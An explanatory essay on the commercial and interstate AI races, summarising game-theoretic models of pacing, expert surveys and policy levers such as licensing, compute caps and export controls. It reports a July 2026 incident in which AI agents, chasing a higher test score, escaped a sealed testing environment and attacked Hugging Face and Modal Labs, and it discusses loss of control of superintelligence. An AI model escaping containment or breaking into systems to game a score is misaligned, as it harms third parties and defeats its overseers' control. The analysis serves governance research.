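# Commercial and interstate AI races, and which governance levers reach each

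## The two races and how to tell which one drives a decision

Competition to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) runs at two levels, though politicians and newspapers call both "the AI race." In the *commercial race*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors, researchers and the best model, under the laws of the countries where they operate. In the *interstate race*, states, above all the United States and China, compete for military, economic and technological advantage, with no higher authority to enforce rules. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the speed of AI development, because a California statute has no force over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing does nothing by itself to stop two American firms from cutting corners to compete with each other.

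### The calls to slow down in 2026

According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) escaped the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher test score, and they broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

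A week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* means deliberately slowing, but not necessarily stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 names and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

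The letter's signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which describes both the commercial and the interstate race. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need (text reproduced by thezvi). They don't ask their own employers, or anyone else, to slow down yet. Anthropic had made a similar call in June for a mechanism through which developers and governments could slow or pause together (Quartz, 2026).

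Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that capabilities must now grow more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as July's but more capable might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

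Amodei asks firms to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and asks firms in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He asks more of governments, which he says should require every frontier company to admit evaluators and give legal support to coordination that competition law makes risky. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he says the most effective form of pacing is regulation of all US frontier companies, since it covers those that won't cooperate. He also wants governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify one.

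The essay calls for slowing the commercial race, but it also contains a plan for staying ahead in the interstate one. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He therefore backs restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as measures against model theft and unauthorised *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

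His position has since become more specific. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable and outlined a law built on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the speed limit would be a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to prevent a model from moving on to its own successor without human involvement.

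### Players, prizes and referees

The commercial race is between *frontier developers*, firms that train models at or near the highest capability then available. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), they compete for market share and investors' cash. Karpf says Anthropic is currently winning, citing its preparations to list its shares, its talk of a potential $30 trillion market, and its two profitable quarters in a row. Developers also compete for researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

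Executives in the commercial race plan over short periods, set by funding rounds, quarterly results and release dates. Firms also answer to a government. A court can void an agreement between them, a regulator can refuse permission, and a legislature can change the rules for every domestic competitor at once, so that none loses ground to the others by obeying.

In the interstate race, governments compete for an advantage that a rival state can't easily undo, over a longer horizon than in the commercial race. In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that Washington and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted immediately against evasion of export controls and against distillation. No authority can enforce rules on both governments, so, as Amodei said in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, if the two countries stay evenly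 matched, it makes sense for each to keep pushing ahead, and basically nothing will prevent it. That was his case for export controls, which he thinks are compatible with his worry about racing. His argument depends on the trailing state accepting second place, or at least being unable to do much about it.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, 2019) gives an influential reason to treat racing as a danger in its own right, separate from the dangers of the machines. People tend to sort AI harms into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to the last step before the harm, the faulty system or the malicious user. It adds *structural risk*, which covers the surroundings and incentives that lead people to that step, and the ways AI changes those surroundings. For example, a laboratory chief might drop a month of testing because a rival will release on Monday.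 She is neither malicious nor incompetent, and firing her would change little because her successor would face the same rival. A remedy has to change the situation, and commercial and interstate races need different remedies because they differ in whether someone can order all the competitors to wait.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts scored the severity of 24 risks over the following five years on a scale from 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics" averaged 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (95 percent interval: 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations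 and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

In a second scenario, with pragmatic safety measures in place, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and five stayed above 10 percent, but competitive dynamics was not one of the five. The panel seems to have thought that racing was a very serious risk that safety measures could reduce. But Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of opinion. The definition the experts read also covered "AI developers or state-like actors" together. Some experts may have pictured OpenAI against Google and others America against China, and nobody can now separate their answers.

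### Firms with a state behind them

The two races overlap within firms. A government that is a firm's customer, partner and regulator can pull it into the interstate race whether or not its managers want to join. In June 2026 Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, to carry out offensive cyber operations with AI. That month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Both accounts come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

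*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest thing to an observation of firms and states racing together. It describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments (the United States, China) and technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent), all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The organisers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. An outside specialist then used structured questions to ask the three senior facilitators what they had seen, and their answers fell into twelve recurring patterns.

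Several patterns in the games relate to how the commercial and interstate races connect. Company teams usually raced one another, stressed safety when they talked to governments, and often neglected it in their own plans. As the game went on, American firms formed a bloc with the American government, and Chinese firms with the Chinese government. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. A bloc that was clearly losing often used military action to stop the other from deploying. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets was among the most common moves in all the games.

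Cooperation usually required government intervention, either through nationalisation, which Chinese teams found easier, or through a public-private partnership, which suited American teams. Even teams that had agreed to slow down had trouble trusting one another, and deception was common. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

This evidence rests on the memory and judgement of three people who ran the games and helped to write the paper. Most of the players were not the people who would make the real decisions. The designers also put every table into race-like conditions from the start, so the games can't show whether a race would have arisen otherwise. They are better evidence of how people behave once in a race, and the pattern of firms merging into national blocs deserves attention. It suggests that a measure designed for the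 commercial race will work only for a limited time, because firms act less like commercial competitors as the technology seems to get closer to being militarily decisive.

### Five levers

A *lever* is a legal, economic or diplomatic measure meant to change how fast or how carefully competitors develop AI. Its *reach* is the set of competitors whose choices it can change, by force of law, by cost or by agreement. Five levers dominate the debate:

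- An antitrust exemption shields specified cooperation between competitors, such as a joint promise to delay training, from competition law.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, without prior permission from an authority.
- A compute cap sets a legal ceiling on the arithmetic operations that go into training one model, or on the computing capacity that one actor may hold.
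- An export control restricts the sale or rental of specified goods, software or services to foreign buyers; for AI the main goods are advanced chips.
- A verified treaty commits states to limits and gives each of them a way to check that the others comply.

### Four questions to ask of a decision

To choose among the levers, one needs to know which competitors are pushing the decision that one would like to change. Public statements are a poor guide, because a firm has reasons to talk about China and a government has reasons to talk about jobs. These questions work better:

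1. Whom does the decision-maker watch? Look for the rival that appears in the document itself: a company, a country, a table of test scores.
2. Would the decision stand if the domestic rivals vanished? Would it stand if the foreign ones did? Take away one group at a time and leave everything else in place.
3. Who pays if the decision-maker goes slower: shareholders, or the country's position against another state?
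4. Who could forbid the decision? It may be a court, a regulator, a legislature or nobody.

Which race drives a decision depends mostly on whether the decision would change without domestic rivals or without foreign ones. The commercial race drives it if only the loss of domestic rivals would change it, and the interstate race does if only the loss of foreign rivals would. If the decision would stand in both cases, racing isn't the cause, and a lever aimed at racing won't change it.

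Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

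This is a commercial-race decision on each count. The condition, as reported, concerns a competitor rather than a country. If every Chinese laboratory vanished, Anthropic would still face OpenAI and Google. On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the median stay in first place is about seven weeks. A lead that short is hard to call significant, so the change would stand. If the American rivals vanished instead, the nearest pursuers would be Chinese firms roughly half a year behind, and Anthropic could keep the old pledge far more often (how often depends on what it means by "significant"). A pause would cost Anthropic revenue and its investors money, and Congress or a licensing authority could impose one on all the American firms together.

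Anthropic's leaders would describe this somewhat differently. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and there is no reason to doubt that he means it. Both races limit how far Anthropic could slow down, but the commercial race does so much sooner, because a commercial rival is seven weeks away and a foreign one is six months away.

A leading firm can sometimes delay its work despite commercial competition. La Nación reported that Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. It had also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities. Six weeks is most of a typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. Whether the firms behind the leader would do the same is a question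 for formal models of racing.

Washington's refusal to slow down gives a different result. Within a week of Amodei's essay, President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House had already named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued that "every month counts" because China was only six to nine months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

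Here the rival the administration is watching is a country. Its argument would still hold if all the American developers merged into one company, but not if the Chinese developers disappeared. The administration fears for the country's position, not for any firm's earnings. Congress could forbid the refusal by passing a pacing law over the president's objections, but no outside authority can make either the United States or China wait.

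This diagnosis needs qualifying, because by mid-September Trump had also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, as Axios reported that month. That is an objection to regulation itself, and it would apply even if China had no AI laboratories. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does recommend steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House has agreed to an incident hotline with China, as Amodei notes with approval. But the administration rejected slowing down. An antitrust exemption would not change that position, because the president isn't worried about American firms colluding. A credible check on China might change it, as might evidence that slowing down would reduce the American lead by less than he supposes.

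Amodei's own proposal is hard to assign to one race, and readers have tended to classify it by the race they care about. Some see a commercial motive. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, sets the company's June appeal beside its reported filing, days earlier, for a share listing at close to $1 trillion. On the American right, The American Conservative predicted a cartel of established firms, since newcomers can't afford heavy compliance. China's official response attributes the proposal to interstate rivalry. Alberto quotes the state-owned *Global Times*, which saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports the same suspicion of a coordinated effort.

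Applying the second question to each clause of the proposal makes the dispute more manageable. Without domestic rivals, Anthropic could set its own pace and would not need an industry agreement, so the agreement clause belongs to the commercial race. Without Chinese rivals, the chip restrictions would have no purpose, so they belong to the interstate race. Even if the critics are right about who benefits, a given clause may still work.

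### How far apart the competitors are

The cases above relied on two figures for the gap, seven weeks and half a year. Several others are in circulation, and people quote them as if they all measured the same thing. Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured a lag on hacking tasks. The US Commerce Department evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. 80,000 Hours compared scores across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated both the current gap and the gap that would exist if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely.

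| Source | Distance | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 7 weeks | median stay in first place on its capabilities index |
| Epoch AI | about 4 months | best open-weight models against the best of any kind |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | trailing models against leading ones, on cyber tasks only |
| 80,000 Hours | about 6.5 months | best Chinese scores today against the date when American models had similar ones |
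| US Commerce Department | about 8 months | one Chinese model against the American frontier |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | Chinese AI against American AI at present |
| ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 months | the same gap if Chinese firms could not follow closely |

The seven-week figure describes how quickly leaders at the frontier overtake one another. It has nothing to do with China, because two American companies dominate that frontier, in Alberto's judgement. The open-weight figure compares ways of publishing a model, not countries. Most leading Chinese firms publish the weights of their best models, but some American firms publish open weights too. The cyber figure covers only one skill, and the Commerce Department's figure covers only one product.

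The remaining figures do compare the two countries, but they measure a lag, which is the time since American models scored what Chinese models score now. If a *lead* is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability, it equals the lag only when both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model scores 120 on some index, the best Chinese model scores 113, and American scores have been rising by 14 points a year. The lag is half a year. If Chinese laboratories could gain only 7 points a year on their own, they would need a year to reach 120, so the lead would be twice the lag.

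Chinese developers may well be slower on their own. ChinaTalk calls their advantage from following American firms *drafting*, after a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. Distillation is part of it, but Chinese developers can also adopt efficiency gains that American firms have already proven, buy the same training material more cheaply, read about promising techniques in blog posts, or profit from stolen secrets. On this account, the gap is 6 or 7 months with drafting and would be 13 or 14 without it. The lag may therefore not shrink one for one when American firms slow down, because Chinese developers would gain less from following them. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. However, the estimate of the gap without drafting is a counterfactual that nobody can test unless drafting stops.

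The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, yet its visible lead is only half a year. Drafting, in which the follower benefits from the leader's work, helps explain this. The other reason is that each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, and a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, enough for only a few steps.

All these comparisons also rest on models that outsiders can test. Public rankings don't cover the models a company keeps internal, such as the OpenAI research model that, according to Holland & Knight, ran about 95 percent of the agents in the July break-in. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That may be too strong for rough comparisons, but it is a fair warning against writing "a lead of six months" into law. Sacks treats a lag on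 tests as a lead in power when he says "every month counts", and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a policy target that hasn't been reached, so no one has measured it.

### What China is racing for

Measuring the distance between the two sides also only makes sense if they have the same goal. Some analysts think their goals differ and that Beijing cares more about *diffusion*, the spread of AI through factories, offices and public services, than about having the most capable model.

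The best evidence is the "AI Plus" guidelines that China's State Council issued in August 2025. They set targets for use, aiming for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The behaviour of Chinese firms fits this aim. Most let anyone download their best models free, which has made the models popular around the world, including in the United States, but has earned little money. By 80,000 Hours' count, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A country trying to reach the frontier alone would be unlikely to give its rival its best models every few months.

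The State Council's 2017 AI plan is evidence against this view. It called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and no later document has withdrawn the goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was aiming at artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Staying about half a year behind the leaders on a sixteenth of their computing power takes serious effort at the frontier. The official protest that Amodei's plan would shut China out of "cutting-edge technology", which Alberto quotes from the *Global Times*, also suggests that the government cares about having that technology.

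It is hard to tell whether China prefers diffusion or merely lacks chips, because both would produce much the same behaviour. A state that can't train the largest models has every reason to spread smaller ones and call that a strategy. The evidence best fits a split inside China, where the government plans mainly for the use of AI while several firms pursue the frontier for much the same reasons as American firms. If so, the Chinese developers are in a commercial race of their own, and Beijing could stop them more easily than Washington could stop OpenAI. American policy that assumes China is racing as a single actor may then be aimed at the wrong threat. But the split could close quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first state with self-improving AI would gain a lasting military advantage, since a plan for diffusion would give them little reason to stay behind.

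## When competitors will slow down without being made to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and asks why coordination should be so hard when each side says it wants to coordinate.

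Economists and political scientists study this question with formal models, in which they reduce a race to a few quantities and look for an *equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. The models can show which quantities would have to change before slowing down becomes a firm's best choice, but they are far too simple to forecast what OpenAI will do next spring.

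### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes the scoring rule as *c* − *s*, with the highest score winning, so a team can raise its score by cutting safety. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

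How much safety the teams give up depends on their *enmity*, which is how much each minds losing to another. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.2 in capability (the numbers are invented). The follower can win by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the leader's. At enmity 1 it has nothing to lose by doing so, and the leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5 a safe defeat is worth half a victory to the follower, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4. At enmity 0.2 the leader can be perfectly safe. In general, the leader's safety is its capability lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

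Extra teams make a disaster more likely, partly because the best two of many competitors tend to be more closely matched than the best two of a few. The danger grows most when taking risks matters more than skill. A windfall clause, a promise by firms to share extraordinary profits, is attractive because giving the losers a share of the winner's gains reduces enmity.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another. A team has more reason to reduce its safety margin when it knows a rival is just behind than when it knows nothing about its rivals. EA Forum's *ai race* points out that publicising this result could do harm, because developers might become secretive and lose the chance to build trust.

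*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It compares three cases: nobody knows anyone's capability, each state knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. Learning about a rival's capability can make the race either safer or more dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. The 2023 paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous the more *decisive* it is, meaning the more a small lead raises the chance of winning.

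A wide gap between rivals can calm a race if the state that is behind doesn't gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may not wait. Human players may also be less patient, judging by the result stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

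*Racing to the precipice* models teams that choose their level of safety only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Hassabis and Amodei said they would be willing to slow down in that situation.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the missing responses. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

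Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The rate at which it happens, called the *hazard*, depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

In the model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits.

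Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both advance at speed *g* and take no risk. If one firm is ahead, it holds back at the right moment to let the other catch up. Racing means that both firms advance at speed 1 forever. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

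- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

Both cutoffs come from comparing the extra profit from speed with the risk. If both firms race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − *g*, and its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than that, each firm gains from racing, even though disaster would ruin both. Threats can't sustain permanent pacing in this range, because a firm that races from a tie is guaranteed at least the payoff from mutual racing, whatever its rival does.

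The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. This firm loses more by slowing down, because it gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth and its rival doesn't slow down in return. A leader will slow down anyway, at least for a while, only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that loss. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone.

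This example applies the cutoffs to a constant hazard of 0.3, with α = 2 and β = 1. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation is not from the paper.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What a hazard of 0.3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the firms race |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | either racing or pacing is stable |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing wins |

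At *g* = 0.5, racing together adds 0.5 to each firm's profit growth rate and 0.3 to the hazard, so the firms race. At *g* = 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never slows gains only 0.2 from racing, which is less than the 0.3 it risks. When *g* is between 0.7 and 0.85, either racing or slowing down can last. The rows of the table differ only in how fast safety research moves; the danger of the technology and the firms' desire for profit are the same throughout.

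Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing, as does greater patience when the hazard rises with capability. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily above it, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety progress is close to the top speed, because small overshoots are nearly harmless.

"Pacing wins" also depends on where the firms start. With *g* = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, which the paper uses in several figures, two tied firms will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 0.08 units of time, or about one month if a unit is a year. If the wait would be longer, they will race forever, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to the danger in the meantime. Firms are therefore less likely to slow down voluntarily as capability pulls ahead of safety, which is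 a reason to act early.

Nobody has measured α, β, *g* or the hazard for real companies. The model also doesn't let firms invest in safety, since the threshold rises at a rate they can't affect. I'd be wary of using these cutoffs to claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a particular range.

### Models that stay inside the company

A firm can match a rival's restraint only if it can observe that restraint, and companies keep their newest models private. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new capability. A firm that speeds up gains a hidden lead of 1 − *g* per unit of time, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing, the lead is permanent.

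Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. At a high enough hazard, it holds at any lag, although mutual racing is then also an equilibrium under a somewhat weaker definition. In between, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. As another illustration, in the table row where *g* is 0.8, again with a discount rate of 3, pacing holds only up to a lag of about 0.31 units of time, or sixteen weeks if a unit is a year. Two firms in that position would pace if they released every model within three months, but would race if they held models back for six.

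Outside evaluators with access to internal models shorten the lag, which Fudenberg and Koh say can make pacing easier to sustain. Their analysis probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, whereas an internal model was behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face.

A firm can slow down safely if it knows that a rival has slowed down. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because that finding is about knowing that a rival is close behind, which tempts a team to cut corners. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its test scores.

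A firm that can see its rival's behaviour may still keep racing if it suspects that the rival would never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and neither firm is sure the other is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, rational firms may stop together or race forever. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the likelihood falls as trust rises.

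Faster detection can even do harm at some levels of trust. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being rational. Both firms stop immediately if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation returns only when the delay falls below that range. A half-built inspection system might therefore be worse than none, though the example assumes an extremely high hazard and very little trust.

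*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) addressed the same problem earlier, without a formal model. It lists five conditions that help companies cooperate: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Most of these have counterparts in the later models. For instance, the shared loss corresponds to the hazard, and a short lag keeps the advantage from cheating small.

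### What each lever changes

The five levers work on different quantities, so a lever that suits one range of hazard may be useless in another.

| Lever | Quantity it changes | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | which equilibrium the firms settle on, and the lag if they share information about internal models | between the cutoffs |
| Licensing | the profit from capability above the safety threshold (α), or the top speed if training also needs permission | in every range, for the firms it covers |
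| Compute cap | the top speed | in every range, for the firms it covers |
| Export control | the foreign rival's top speed, and so the gap between the countries | where a wider gap calms the race |
| Verified treaty | the lag before a state sees cheating, and trust | between the cutoffs, for states |

An antitrust exemption lets firms make agreements, but it doesn't make pacing more profitable. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms will agree on something else, or sign a pacing agreement and break it. An exemption could also speed up safety progress by allowing joint research, which would move the cutoffs.

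A cap on top speed can make pacing possible even if it is set above the speed of safety. In the row of the earlier table where *g* is 0.5 and the firms race, cutting the top speed from 1 to 0.75 changes the term 1 − *g* in both cutoffs to 0.75 − *g*, so they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.3 now lies between them, and pacing becomes possible. At a top speed of 0.6, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing wins. This substitution isn't in the paper, and it assumes a constant hazard. A real compute cap would do less, because better algorithms also raise capability.

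AI that automates AI research can have the opposite effect. It raises the top speed, and if safety research doesn't speed up as much, both cutoffs rise and firms that used to pace start racing.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms. They say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would apply there unchanged.

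Suppose two governments estimate the hazard differently, one at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, when the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4. The second government will race because its estimate is below the lower cutoff. The first will race in response because its estimate is below the upper cutoff, so the less worried government causes both to race. However worried a government is, it can reduce the danger by slowing alone only while it leads, because the hazard depends on whoever is ahead.

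Fear also won't restrain a competitor unless stopping removes the danger. In an extension of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, the risk persists after everyone has stopped. Higher risk then prolongs the race, because the players have little left to protect. A government might reason the same way if it thought dangerous AI was bound to exist anyway. But a government answers for its citizens' lives as well as for revenue, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who count the losses to society find pacing easier to sustain.

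The model has two players, so in this respect it fits Washington and Beijing better than it fits the American AI industry. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for firms that can observe each other perfectly extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops expects the rest to see it and follow. But the more firms there are, the less likely it is that all of them are willing to stop. If each of four rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing, the chance that all four are is only 66 percent.

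States may also want power over each other more than they want growth, in which case a profit function that rewards both sides for joint progress is wrong. As β approaches α, joint progress becomes worth nothing, and the lower cutoff falls to zero while the upper one stays the same. Pacing is then possible at almost any hazard, but racing is also possible until the hazard is high. Restraint is therefore still possible under pure rivalry, but trust and verification matter more. This result does not hold if the first state to reach some level of capability wins everything, because profits in the model rise smoothly. Emery-Xu and colleagues' discouraging finding about decisive races is a better guide to that case.

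Finally, a government that is losing can hack or bomb its rival's data centres, as losing blocs often did in the Intelligence Rising games, whereas firms in these models can only speed up or slow down. The prospect of sabotage makes a lead worth less, which could discourage racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) warns that such a standoff is stable only if each country can see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them, and both conditions could disappear if training no longer needs many thousands of advanced chips.

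### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race defeats its own purpose. The paper is about *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It grants the racers' two premises, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. It derives three dangers from those premises.

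The first is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not escalate. Secrecy would not solve this, because China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal the research, and the American lead would disappear if it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

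The second danger is losing control of the system. An advantage can be decisive only if capability grows too fast for rivals to catch up, and growth that fast leaves very little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that a race to protect democracy might end it, because whoever controlled a system that could defeat every foreign army could also override the American constitution.

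Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does best by cheating, whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so even quite poor verification could work.

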